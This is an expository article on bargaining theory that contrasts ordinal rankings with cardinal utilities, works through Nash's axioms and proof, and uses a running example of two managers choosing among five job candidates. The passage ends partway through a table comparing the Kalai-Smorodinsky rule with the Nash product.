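# Bargaining over finitely many outcomes with rankings or with cardinal utilities

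## The bargaining problem, and two ways to describe what the parties want

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with parties who can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. Suppose two managers share a department with one vacancy and five shortlisted candidates, a, b, c, d and e. Either manager can block an appointment, and if they cannot agree, the post stays empty. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (Erlich, Hazon and Kraus, 2018) mentions this sort of hiring decision and a couple choosing an apartment as everyday negotiations over a finite list.

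This ordinary case fits badly with the standard theory, which goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash assumed that the parties have a continuum of possible agreements and that numbers can express how much each party wants each agreement. The managers have only five candidates, and they may be unable to do more than rank them.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible outcomes, two or more parties with preferences over them, and a disagreement outcome, which results if the parties do not agree. For the managers, the disagreement outcome is that the post stays empty. In a more complicated example from Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff on the Union's exports. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays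 in force and the country does not join. Kıbrıs also points out that any one party can cause disagreement alone, because an agreement needs everyone's consent.

Because each party can walk away, a first, minimal test of an outcome is whether it is individually rational, meaning that every party finds it at least as good as disagreement. If the second manager would rather leave the post empty than hire a, then a is not individually rational, however much the first manager likes a.

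A second test concerns waste. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the others. If both managers prefer b to some sixth candidate, hiring the sixth candidate would be a mistake by their own standards. The test does not measure fairness. One manager's clear favourite is always Pareto-optimal, even if the other manager strongly dislikes that candidate. The result also depends on which alternatives are available, so an outcome can pass the test on one list and fail it on a longer one.

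A bargaining rule, or solution, is a function that picks one or more outcomes for every bargaining problem in a given class. Kıbrıs describes two ways to interpret a rule. Nash meant it as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do. Others treat it as a prescription that an arbitrator could apply, and judge it by whether its recommendations are good.

*Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* (Kıbrıs and Sertel, 2007) lets a rule return one or more outcomes, because rankings alone may not single one out. Suppose there are only two candidates and each manager prefers a different one. The managers' rankings are then mirror images, so a rule that uses only rankings, favours neither manager and ignores the candidates' names has no basis for choosing one candidate over the other.

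### Rankings, and the numbers people attach to them

Preferences are ordinal if they only rank the outcomes. Suppose the first manager ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e, from best to worst, with the empty post last. An ordinal utility function represents this ranking by giving better outcomes higher numbers. It could assign 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the six outcomes, or 1,000, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both sets of numbers contain the same information, so the 1,000 doesn't show that the manager strongly prefers candidate a.

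Roth (1979), in *Ordinal Models of Bargaining*, states that if a function u represents a party's preferences over riskless alternatives, then so does m(u) for any increasing function m, meaning any function for which m(x) is greater than m(y) exactly when x is greater than y. The gaps between utility values can change as long as their order stays the same.

This makes ordinary arithmetic on such numbers worthless. *Decision Theory* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, demonstrates this with two gambles. The first offers even chances of two prizes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and the second offers even chances of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Relabeling the 5 as a 10 preserves the order of the four prizes but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

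Bargaining rules that add or multiply utilities have the same problem. Kıbrıs and Sertel note that Nash's rule and several of its best-known alternatives are not well defined when preferences are rankings, because the answer would depend on which numbers someone chose to represent the rankings.

Cardinal utility allows much less relabelling. One may only move the zero and change the unit, replacing u by αu + β with α > 0. Temperature scales differ in the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but on both scales the step from 10°C to 30°C is twice the step from 30°C to 40°C. Saying that the gap between a and b is a fifth of the gap between b and c is therefore meaningful with cardinal utilities, but not with ordinal ones.

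### Getting cardinal numbers out of choices among lotteries

People can usually rank job candidates, but few could explain what it would mean to like one of them 2.3 times as much as another. The usual solution requires only that they also rank lotteries, which are agreements to pick an outcome at random with stated probabilities. Frank Ramsey suggested this method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944.

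*Decision Theory* illustrates this with holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok falls between the other two, we offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We can choose the two endpoint values freely, and the person's answers then determine every other value. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75, and if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4.

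The method works only if the person's choices among lotteries are consistent. Nash, who adopted the theory from von Neumann and Morgenstern, set out the conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For any such A, B and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, so no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability cannot offset it. A mixture of two equally good options is as good as either. Replacing one part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the lottery equally good.

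Under these conditions there is a utility function u with the property

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B),

where pA + (1 − p)B stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. In words, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call this average expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is exactly what makes it cardinal. (Whether the resulting numbers measure strength of preference, or only willingness to take risks, remains in dispute.)

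Each utility scale, however, applies to only one person. Two people may both be indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 lottery, and so have identical utility functions, while one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Their choices among lotteries would not reveal the difference. So without a further assumption, nobody can add one party's utility to the other's or work out which of them gains more from a deal.

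### Five outcomes, with numbers

Now suppose both managers have answered enough questions about lotteries to determine the following utilities. The first manager is party 1 and the second is party 2.

| Outcome | Worth to party 1 | Worth to party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 |
| b | 9 | 3 |
| c | 4 | 4 |
| d | 2 | 8 |
| e | 1 | 10 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 |

Because disagreement is worth 0 to each party and its favourite is worth 10, every other entry corresponds to a probability. Party 1 values b at 9, so it is indifferent between hiring b for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of a and a 10% chance of an empty post. Party 2 values b at 3, so it would accept in place of b a 30% chance of e and a 70% chance of an empty post. Both parties value c at 4, which means that each places c four tenths of the way from an empty post to its own favourite, but not that they would be equally pleased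 with c.

Party 1 ranks the outcomes a, b, c, d, e, and party 2 ranks them in the reverse order. Any move along the list helps one party and hurts the other, so all five outcomes are Pareto-optimal. Both parties also prefer all five to disagreement, so all five are individually rational, and these two basic tests eliminate none of them.

The utilities are less symmetrical than the rankings, which don't show how large the differences between outcomes are. Party 1 loses one point going from a to b and another five going from b to c. Party 2's utility changes most between c and d.

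### From a list to points, and from points to a region

Nash plots a bargaining problem with party 1's utility on the horizontal axis and party 2's on the vertical axis. The five candidates become isolated points at (10, 1), (9, 3), (4, 4), (2, 8) and (1, 10), and disagreement is at the origin. The plot does not show the candidates' actual qualities. As Kıbrıs observes, two negotiations with the same set of points and the same disagreement point count as the same problem in this framework, however different they are in real life.

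Kıbrıs and Sertel use only the rankings to plot a problem with the same pattern, in which the parties rank five options in exactly opposite orders. An option's score for each party is the number of outcomes, including disagreement, that the party ranks below it. The resulting points are (5, 1), (4, 2), (3, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 5), which are evenly spaced along a straight line. This scoring method produces the even spacing, so the spacing isn't evidence of how strongly the parties feel. Both plots correctly show the managers' rankings, but only the first also includes their answers about lotteries.

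Lotteries fill in the space between outcomes. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple who cannot decide between the park and the movies agree to toss a coin, or to let Sunday's weather decide. Suppose the managers agree to toss a coin between a and e. Before the coin lands, the agreement is worth 5.5 to each of them, the average of 10 and 1, so it lies halfway along the straight line between a and e. Raising the probability of a moves the point towards a, and every point on the line corresponds to some such lottery. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so the set of utility pairs open to the parties is always convex once they may use lotteries freely.

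For the managers, the lotteries over the five candidates and the empty post fill a four-sided region with corners at the origin, a, b and e. Candidates c and d lie in the interior. A coin toss between b and e is worth 5 to party 1 and 6.5 to party 2, so both prefer it to c. A lottery with a 20% chance of b and an 80% chance of e is worth 2.6 and 8.6, so both prefer it to d. Allowing lotteries therefore adds compromises between the existing options and also means that c and d are no longer Pareto-optimal, as they were on the original list.

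Two managers might not agree to draw an appointment from a hat. *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) excludes lotteries from the offers negotiators can make, on the ground that most real negotiations exclude them.

### Why short lists and bare rankings are common

Some negotiations look continuous. In Kıbrıs's accession example, the parties can choose any tariff rate between 0 and 1. But many things people bargain over are indivisible, such as a candidate, an apartment, or a site for a new office. Kıbrıs and Sertel claim that most real-life negotiations violate Nash's assumptions because they take place over a countable and often finite number of alternatives. They extend the claim to money, which has a smallest unit. Two people dividing $100 in whole cents have 10,001 possible divisions, though whether so fine a grid behaves like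 a continuum is a separate question.

Nash's first example also has finitely many outcomes before lotteries are allowed. Two people, Bill and Jack, have no money and barter nine objects. Each object either changes hands or stays with its owner, so there are 512 possible bargains. Nash can draw the possible pairs of utilities as a solid polygon only because Bill and Jack may also agree on lotteries over these bargains.

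More practically, bare rankings are common because they are easier to get than utilities. Erlich and colleagues note that asking people for utilities means asking how much they prefer one outcome to another, and that researchers have long criticised such questions as too hard to answer. Designers of negotiating software mostly assume that they have the utilities anyway. Hazon and colleagues add that designers who have only rankings commonly convert them into utilities, using assumptions that are far from trivial.

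### Four positions

A theorist therefore chooses whether the possible outcomes form a continuum or a finite list, and whether to describe the parties' preferences with cardinal utilities or rankings. Researchers have studied all four combinations.

Nash keeps cardinal utilities and allows lotteries, so that any finite list of outcomes becomes a continuum. A few axioms then determine a unique solution.

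Others use cardinal utilities without lotteries. For example, *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (Mariotti, 1998) characterises Nash's solution on classes of problems that may all have finitely many alternatives.

Other work keeps the continuum of outcomes but gives up cardinal utilities, so relabelling a party's utilities in a way that preserves their order must not change the choice. *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* (2001) takes this approach, as does *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), which takes the practice of judging an outcome by its place in each party's ranking and extends it to infinitely many outcomes.

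Finally, Kıbrıs and Sertel, like Wilkie and Conley (2004) in *The Ordinal Egalitarian Solution for Finite Choice Sets*, look for a rule that uses only a finite list of outcomes and each party's ranking of them, as in the managers' situation.

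## Nash's position: lotteries supply the continuum

Lotteries turn a short list of outcomes into a solid region in the utility diagram, and four conditions are then enough to single out one point in that region.

To get this result, Nash idealised the bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes. He set the utility of disagreement at zero for both, which leaves only the units of the two scales free. He then assumed that S, the set of utility pairs the parties can reach, is convex and compact. Convexity comes from the lotteries. Compactness means that S is bounded and includes its boundary, so a quantity such as u1 × u2 has a maximum in S. Nash also excluded cases where the parties cannot both gain.

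### The four axioms

A solution picks one point, c(S), from each set S. Nash required this point to be Pareto-optimal, though a weak version is enough for his proof, namely that no point in S is better for both parties. Two people who each want as much as they can get would not settle on a bargain when another is better for both.

The symmetry axiom requires c(S) to lie on the line u1 = u2 whenever S is symmetric about that line. Nash justified this by assuming that the parties have equal bargaining skill. Kıbrıs notes that without symmetry, a family of rules satisfies the other axioms. These rules maximise the same product, but with each party's gain raised to a power that represents its bargaining strength.

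Scale invariance reflects the arbitrary units of utility. Doubling all of party 1's utilities stretches the diagram sideways but changes nothing about the two people, so the solution should stretch with the diagram and pick the same agreement. Nash observed that the diagram is fixed only up to changes of scale but did not list this among his numbered assumptions, and later writers made it an axiom.

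Critics have attacked independence of irrelevant alternatives more than any of Nash's other axioms. If the parties would settle on some point when a set T is available, the axiom requires them to settle on the same point when only a subset S containing it is available. Nash argued that people who regard a bargain as fair given all of T should be willing to promise not to pursue anything outside S, which would put them in the same position as people who had only S to begin with.

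### The proof, and the step that needs convexity

Nash proved that exactly one solution satisfies all four axioms. It picks the point of S with the largest Nash product, u1 × u2, among the points where both parties gain. It is easy to check that this rule satisfies the axioms, but harder to show that no other rule does.

1. Find the point with the largest product. Compactness guarantees that there is one. Convexity guarantees that there is only one, because if two different points tied, a coin toss between them would have a larger product than either.

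2. Change the units of the two utility scales so that this point becomes (1, 1). Scale invariance permits the change. It multiplies every product by the same constant, so (1, 1) still has the largest.

3. Show that no point of S lies above the line u1 + u2 = 2. Suppose one did, at (y1, y2), with y1 + y2 = 2 + ε and ε greater than zero. Consider a lottery that gives this point with probability p and (1, 1) otherwise. Its product is

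(1 − p + p·y1)(1 − p + p·y2) = 1 + εp + p²(y1·y2 − 1 − ε).

When p is small, p² is much smaller, so εp outweighs the last term and the product exceeds 1. But 1 is the largest product in S, so no such point exists.

4. Draw a large square that is symmetric about the diagonal, has one side on the line u1 + u2 = 2, and contains all of S. Call it T. By symmetry c(T) is on the diagonal, and by Pareto-optimality it is the farthest point out, (1, 1). Since S lies inside T and contains (1, 1), independence of irrelevant alternatives gives c(S) = (1, 1). Changing the units back completes the proof.

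The proof depends on convexity in step 3, because the lottery has to belong to S. For example, on the managers' list without lotteries, candidate b has the largest product, 9 × 3 = 27. Rescaling moves b to (1, 1) and e to about (0.11, 3.33), whose coordinates sum to 3.44. So e lies well above the line, but there is no contradiction, because the managers can't choose the mixture of b and e that would have beaten b. The square in step 4 then no longer contains the whole list, so the proof fails, and any defence of the Nash product without lotteries needs a different one.

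### The managers' lottery

With lotteries, the outer edge of the managers' region runs in a straight line from a to b and in another from b to e. Between a and b the product rises all the way to b, so the solution must be at b or beyond it. A lottery that hires e with probability q and b otherwise is worth 9 − 8q to party 1 and 3 + 7q to party 2. The product is

(9 − 8q)(3 + 7q) = 27 + 39q − 56q²,

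which is largest at q = 39/112, or about 0.35. The managers should therefore hire b with probability about 0.65 and e with probability about 0.35. The agreement is worth about 6.21 to party 1 and 5.44 to party 2, and its product is about 33.8.

Compared with hiring b for certain, party 1's gain over an empty post falls by 31% and party 2's rises by 81%. The product of the gains rises whenever a small change helps one party by a larger percentage than it hurts the other. Percentages do not depend on units, so Nash's rule can weigh the two parties' gains without a common scale.

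Candidate a plays no part in this solution, so if a withdraws, Nash's rule still selects the same lottery. Party 2 could fairly object, because the most party 1 could get has fallen from 10 to 9. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) grants that a party has a valid argument against independence of irrelevant alternatives when the lost options were all good for its opponent. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule in 1975 that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. With the full list of candidates, this rule gives each party 5.8. After a withdraws, it gives party 1 about 5.48 and party 2 about 6.08.

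Nash's solution does not always require a lottery. In his barter example, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, and no lottery gives a larger product of gains than this swap. The managers need a lottery because no candidate on their list is near the point (6.21, 5.44).

### The solution as a contest of threats

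*The Nash Solution*, a chapter in a game theory textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, treats the product of the bargainers' utilities as a technical device with no straightforward interpretation. The chapter follows *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992), which defines the solution without mentioning utility.

Suppose the parties have provisionally agreed on y. One of them demands x instead and backs the demand with steps that will make the talks collapse with probability 1 − p. The threat is credible if this party prefers a lottery that gives x with probability p, and disagreement otherwise, to y for certain. The other party can resist if it would rather insist on y at the same risk of collapse than accept x. An agreement is the solution if the other party can resist every credible threat against it.

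Suppose the managers have provisionally agreed to hire b. Party 2 demands the 65/35 lottery and creates a 40% risk of collapse. A 60% chance of the lottery is worth 0.6 × 5.44 = 3.26 to party 2, more than the 3 it gets from b, so the threat is credible. If party 1 holds out for b, it can expect 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, less than the 6.21 it would get by accepting the lottery, so it gives in.

Suppose instead that the parties start from the lottery and party 1 demands b at a 30% risk of collapse. This threat is also credible, because a 70% chance of b is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 to party 1, slightly more than the lottery's 6.21. But party 2 expects 0.7 × 5.44 = 3.81 from holding out and only 3 from giving in, so it holds out and the lottery stands.

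Expressing these comparisons in utilities gives the Nash product. Party i's threat is credible when p is greater than ui(y)/ui(x), and party j can resist when p is at least uj(x)/uj(y). Party j can therefore resist every credible threat exactly when ui(y)/ui(x) is at least uj(x)/uj(y), which rearranges to ui(y)·uj(y) ≥ ui(x)·uj(x). Maximising the Nash product means finding the agreement that neither side can overturn by being more willing to risk a breakdown.

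This explains why risk-averse bargainers do badly under Nash's rule. In one version of Kıbrıs's tariff example, a tariff rate of t gives the European Union utility 1 − t and the candidate country utility t, and the solution is a tariff of one half. If the country becomes risk-averse, with utility √t, the tariff falls to one third. The country still prefers higher tariffs, but it is now less willing to risk losing the deal.

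Osborne and Rubinstein also describe a short procedure from Howard (1992) that leads to the solution without an arbitrator who knows the parties' utilities. Party 1 proposes y. Party 2 answers with an alternative x and a probability p. With probability 1 − p, the talks end in disagreement. Otherwise, party 1 chooses between x and a gamble that gives y with probability p and disagreement with probability 1 − p.

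Party 1 will accept x as long as u1(x) is at least p·u1(y). If x is worse for party 1 than y, party 2 can therefore set p no higher than u1(x)/u1(y), which gives party 2 an expected utility of u1(x)·u2(x)/u1(y). Self-interest therefore leads party 2 to maximise the Nash product, u1(x)·u2(x). Party 1 can foresee this and does best to propose the Nash solution at the start, so the talks never break down. This requires each party to know the other's attitude to risk.

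Rubinstein and colleagues call their version the ordinal Nash solution. The name can mislead because the solution uses each party's ranking of lotteries, and a ranking of the candidates alone is not enough to apply it. The definition also applies to some people whose choices among lotteries violate expected utility theory.

### Applying the axioms to goods instead of diagrams

Nash's theorem uses only the utility diagram, and very different negotiations can have the same diagram. In one of de Clippel's examples, two people divide four dollars in whole dollars, with lotteries allowed, and each dollar adds one unit to the utility of whoever gets it. Two dollars each is the obvious agreement. In another example, one person enjoys risk and the other dislikes it. De Clippel chooses their utility functions so that the diagram stays the same, so Nash's rule must again give each of them a utility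 of 2. An even split of the money now yields utilities of 1 and 3, but tossing a coin for all four dollars yields 2 and 2. The symmetry axiom is easy to accept for the first pair, who are alike, but the second pair have a symmetric diagram despite their different attitudes to risk.

Nash's axioms are far too weak when stated for the actual goods and preferences. John Roemer's *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990) considers lotteries over a fixed, finite set of alternatives. Roemer proves that if we choose any Pareto-optimal lottery for each of finitely many bargaining problems, and the choices do not directly contradict an axiom, then some continuous rule makes all of those choices and satisfies all of Nash's axioms.

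De Clippel recovers Nash's result by adding an axiom called independence of preferences between unfeasible alternatives. It requires the same solution for any two problems that differ only in how the parties rank unavailable alternatives. He also requires that both parties gain something, and that a rule that accepts one lottery also accept any other that both parties find equally good. Only Nash's solution then satisfies all the requirements, even if every problem has finitely many outcomes before the parties add lotteries.

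His proof resembles Nash's. It adds two imaginary prizes, one for each party, which turn the region into a triangle, and then uses independence of irrelevant alternatives to remove them. This reduces the problem to one where either party 1 gets a prize and party 2 gets nothing, or the reverse. The axioms force a 50/50 draw in this case, whatever the prizes are and however the parties feel about risk.

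Roemer had used a version of this problem to criticize Nash's solution. If one party stands to win a silver dollar and the other a Rolls-Royce, the solution still gives each an even chance. Roemer expected people to agree on a much larger chance for the party who would get only the dollar. De Clippel admits that in that party's place he would let the other have the car, but he attributes this to altruism, which his model excludes. Within that model, his theorem implies that anyone who accepts the new axiom and the basic conditions but rejects the even odds must also reject independence of irrelevant alternatives.

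De Clippel considers his new axiom far weaker than the condition that Rubinstein and colleagues call "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which holds the agreements fixed and changes the parties' preferences. But his theorem has a narrower setting, in which each party receives its own bundle of goods and cares only about that bundle, whereas the two managers would share one new colleague. De Clippel (2015), in *On the redundancy of the implicit welfarist axiom in bargaining theory*, extends the result to some preferences that violate expected utility theory.

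### Whether the parties can use lotteries or money

The case for Nash's position is that people choosing from a short list can usually also choose a lottery over the items on it. Tossing a coin is free and can make both sides better off. Both managers would do better with a toss between a and e than with c, the only even-handed candidate, so refusing on principle to toss a coin would leave them both worse off. And when two people want the same indivisible thing, no definite outcome treats them equally, so drawing lots may be the only compromise.

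The parties do not always have to draw lots. Osborne and Rubinstein's convexity assumption requires enough variety among the possible agreements that, for every lottery, there is a definite agreement both parties find just as good. Money can provide this variety. Nash showed that if the value of money to each party is roughly proportional to the amount, the parties should choose the bargain with the largest total gain and use a payment to divide it equally. If each unit of the managers' utility were worth $1,000 to them, they would hire b, for a total of 12 units, and party 1 would pay party 2 $3,000, leaving each with 6 units.

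Most employers would call that payment a bribe. Rules against side payments are common wherever people bargain on behalf of an organisation, and sometimes the parties have no money, like Bill and Jack. They may be able to trade favours instead, so that party 2 accepts b in return for the first pick at the next vacancy. But favours are often large and indivisible too, and adding a few of them lengthens the list of outcomes without turning it into a continuum.

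Hazon and colleagues raised a different objection to lotteries, which is that negotiators hardly ever agree to one. Official lotteries have a long history, and *Social Randomization* mentions the choice of political representatives by lot in ancient Greece and the Italian republics. But those were standing rules for filling offices, not deals between two parties who could each walk away. The naming of Portland, Oregon, in 1845 is a better example, though not much depended on the result. Asa Lovejoy wanted to call the new town Boston, Francis Pettygrove wanted Portland, and they tossed a penny.

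People may avoid lotteries even when lotteries would serve them well. The social theorist Jon Elster has defended tossing a coin to settle child custody disputes. According to the bookseller Akademika's summary, he sets aside cases with an unfit parent and assumes that a long dispute harms the child. He thinks favouring the mother or the main caretaker may work better at first, but sees a long-term case for the coin. Guénard and Landemore (2008), in *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice*, interviewed Elster about the broader view that chance is less likely to be unjust when deliberation cannot settle a question. Elster's argument is a good reason for a court to consider a lottery, but it isn't evidence that parents would agree to one.

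Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, lists two more objections, both from the economist John Harsanyi. One is that a lottery does not make the result equal, since after the draw one party has the prize and the other has nothing. Nash accepted this and wrote that a fair bargain might consist of an agreement to let chance decide who gains in the end. Parties who judge a lottery by its expected utility have no reason to object. But a manager who thinks it wrong to hire by lot will not value the draw at the average of its prizes, so the straight lines in Nash's diagram, which assume that average, are wrong for that manager.

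De Clippel considers a milder view, that the parties should avoid lotteries whenever they can. One can modify Nash's rule to pick a definite outcome if that outcome is exactly as good for both parties as the recommended lottery. The modified rule satisfies all of his axioms except the one about equally good lotteries. It would not help the managers, who have no such outcome.

Harsanyi's other objection is that nothing binds the parties to the result of the lottery. Suppose the managers hold their draw, and reopening the talks would lead to another draw at the same odds. If e wins, party 1 gets an outcome worth 1 but expects 6.21 from a new draw. If b wins, party 2 gets an outcome worth 3 but expects 5.44 from a new draw. Whoever loses wants to start again, so without enforcement no draw would be final. A company can solve this by having its personnel department make the draw and send the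 contract the same day, but two governments in a border dispute have no higher authority to do the same.

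## Cardinal utilities without lotteries: Nash's solution on a finite set

The managers may refuse to hire by lot, or may know that whoever loses a draw will reopen the talks. They can still say which of two lotteries they would prefer, so their utilities are still meaningful. But they cannot agree on a lottery, so they must again choose one of the five candidates or leave the post empty.

Nash's rule selects b from that list, because b has the largest Nash product, 27, against 16 for c and d and 10 for a and e. Party 2 gets only 3 from b, against 5.44 from the lottery, so it may well ask why the product should still determine the choice. Nash's own proof no longer justifies using the product, because the proof needs the lotteries.

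### When one answer is not enough

Without lotteries, the symmetry axiom can also rule out every efficient outcome. Suppose there are only two candidates, worth (1, 2) and (2, 1), and an empty post is worth (0, 0). This set is symmetric, because swapping the two utilities turns each candidate into the other. Nash's axiom therefore requires a solution with u1 = u2, and only the empty post satisfies this. The managers would have to hire nobody, although both would prefer either candidate. With lotteries, they could instead toss a coin between the candidates, which would be worth 1.5 to each manager and satisfy the axiom.

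The usual fix is to let a rule return several outcomes and to weaken the symmetry axiom. If the set is symmetric and the rule picks an outcome, it must also pick that outcome's mirror image. Here it returns both candidates. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, observe that Nash's axiom combined two requirements: anonymity, which means that the rule does not depend on which party is which, and equity, which means that both parties get the same utility. The two coincide when the set is convex and the rule returns a single outcome. They can differ on a finite set, where returning both candidates is anonymous even though neither gives the managers equal utilities.

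The drawback of this repair is that the managers learn nothing new when the rule returns both candidates, and an arbitrator still has to pick one, perhaps by tossing a coin.

### Nash's theorem, two outcomes at a time

Kaneko (1980), in *An extension of the Nash bargaining problem*, showed that Nash's approach works without convexity if a rule may return a set of outcomes. The theorem covers comprehensive sets, in which every pair of utilities between an available pair and disagreement is also available, so the parties can always throw utility away. It also assumes a continuity axiom, which prevents the chosen outcomes from jumping in certain ways when the problem changes slightly. A shortlist of candidates is not comprehensive, since the managers can't hire a slightly worse version of b.

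In 1998 Mariotti extended the result, without the continuity axiom, to classes of problems that include finite lists or consist only of them. The four axioms are Nash's, adapted to rules that can return several outcomes. Weak Pareto-optimality and scale invariance carry over directly, and symmetry takes the mirror-image form just described. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if some outcomes are removed and at least one originally chosen outcome remains, the rule picks exactly the originally chosen outcomes that remain.

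On finite lists, only one rule satisfies all four. It returns every outcome with the largest Nash product among those where both parties gain.

Of the axioms, independence restricts the rule most. By a result of the economist Kenneth Arrow, a rule satisfies independence on finite lists exactly when it always picks the top of some fixed ranking of outcomes. The other axioms then imply that this ranking is by Nash product. The earlier paper *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2004) gives a short proof of a similar theorem for comprehensive sets, and the same idea works on a list. For example, it eliminates candidate d, worth (2, 8), in favour of b, worth (9, 3), as follows.

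1. Invent a candidate z worth (2.7, 10). Both managers prefer z to d, and z has the same product as b, 27. Multiply party 1's utilities by 10 and party 2's by 9. Now b is worth (90, 27) and z is worth (27, 90), so they are mirror images. From a list of b, z and the empty post, a rule that satisfies the axioms must pick both b and z.

2. Add d to this list. The rule cannot pick d or the empty post, because z is better for both parties. It must therefore pick b, z or both. Removing d again must leave its choice unchanged, and step 1 established that the choice from the shorter list is both.

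3. Remove z instead. The rule picked b and z from the longer list, and b remains, so from b, d and the empty post it picks b alone.

4. Return to the managers' full list. If the rule picked d there, independence would require it to pick d from b, d and the empty post as well. Step 3 rules this out.

The same steps eliminate a, c and e. They work because two outcomes that benefit both parties can be rescaled into mirror images exactly when their products are equal. No step mixes two outcomes, so the argument doesn't need lotteries.

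Someone could object that the proof uses candidate z, who does not exist. The proof assumes that a rule has an answer for every conceivable list, and the managers may see no reason to let their views about imaginary candidates settle a real appointment.

The contest of threats from the previous section avoids this objection because it compares available agreements directly, so it also works on a list. Suppose the managers have provisionally agreed on c, and party 1 demands b while creating a 40% risk that the talks collapse. Party 1 expects 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, more than the 4 it gets from c, so the threat is credible. Party 2 expects only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from holding out and would get 3 from b, so it gives in. When party 2 tries to move the agreement from b back to c, party 1 can resist every credible threat.

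But party 1 must create a large risk of collapse, more than 25%, before party 2 will exchange c for b. Two colleagues might not accept that much risk of leaving the post unfilled. On a continuum a party can press for a slightly better agreement at a slight risk, and repeat the move, but on a short list the next agreement may be very different from the current one.

### Fairness instead of independence

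Party 2 might accept all this and still think b unfair. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, agrees with critics that independence is a sensible condition on one person's choices but not obviously on a fair arbitrator's. He replaces it with a principle from the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. One outcome Suppes-Sen dominates another if it is better for both parties, either as it stands or after the parties trade places in it.

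In the managers' original units, b dominates d in this sense. Swapping the managers' utilities in b turns (9, 3) into (3, 9), which gives each manager more than d's (2, 8). An arbitrator could defend choosing d only by arguing that it matters which manager gets the larger number.

This comparison assumes that a unit of party 1's utility counts for as much as a unit of party 2's, and choices among lotteries cannot establish that. Mariotti holds that such comparisons make sense even if nobody can carry them out. Suppose one neighbour wants to play the trumpet and another the drums. An arbitrator who knew that the first would gain twice as much as the second should take that into account when dividing the hours. Without that knowledge, the arbitrator should at least choose a division that satisfies the Suppes-Sen principle whatever the neighbours' true utility scales turn out to be.

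Only b meets this standard on the managers' list. Candidate c fails if party 2's units are worth twice party 1's. Then c is worth (4, 8) and b is worth (9, 6), and trading places turns b into (6, 9), which is better than c for both parties. This depends on the rescaling, since in the original units neither (9, 3) nor (3, 9) beats (4, 4) for both. If party 2's units are worth four times as much as party 1's, b dominates a in the same way, and if they are worth half as much, b dominates e.

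Let x and y be outcomes from which both parties gain, and multiply party 2's utilities by k. If the parties trade places at y, both do better than at x when k·y2 > x1 and y1 > k·x2. Some k satisfies both conditions exactly when x1·x2 < y1·y2. Such an outcome can therefore be challenged at some scale exactly when another has a larger product of utilities.

So on finite lists, a rule satisfies scale invariance and the Suppes-Sen principle exactly when every outcome it picks has the largest Nash product. The rule may pick just one of several tied outcomes, which Nash's symmetry axiom would not allow. The argument doesn't require adding imaginary candidates to the list because, as Mariotti notes, it compares the same physical alternatives under different scales.

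The objection to this principle is that trading places is imaginary. No candidate on the list is worth 3 to party 1 and 9 to party 2, so party 2 could ask why such a candidate should count against c. Mariotti considers this objection and weakens the principle so that trading places matters only if the chosen outcome's mirror image is available. His theorem still holds on convex and comprehensive sets, but it fails on the managers' list. No candidate there is worse for both parties than another, so the weaker principle rules out only leaving the post empty and would permit any of the five appointments.

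The working version of *Fair Bargains* also makes a stronger claim that fails on lists. Under its stricter test, an outcome fails if blending some other outcome with its own mirror image, in some proportion, would be better for both parties. Nash's solution passes on convex sets, and Mariotti remarks that this result also holds on the other classes of problems. But if party 2's units are doubled again, b is worth (9, 6) and e is worth (1, 20). Blending (1, 20) with (20, 1) can give (10, 11), which is better than b for both parties. Such a blend amounts to drawing lots for who takes which place. Without lotteries, the Nash product is still protected against the simple Suppes-Sen complaint, but it loses some of its claim to fairness.

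### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule on a list

Party 2 could appeal instead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. A finite list usually has no outcome that does this exactly, so Tanaka and Nagahisa (2002), in *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, pick every outcome that makes the smaller of the two fractions as large as possible.

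| Candidate | Nash product | Smaller fraction of a party's best |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10% |
| b | 27 | 30% |
| c | 16 | 40% |
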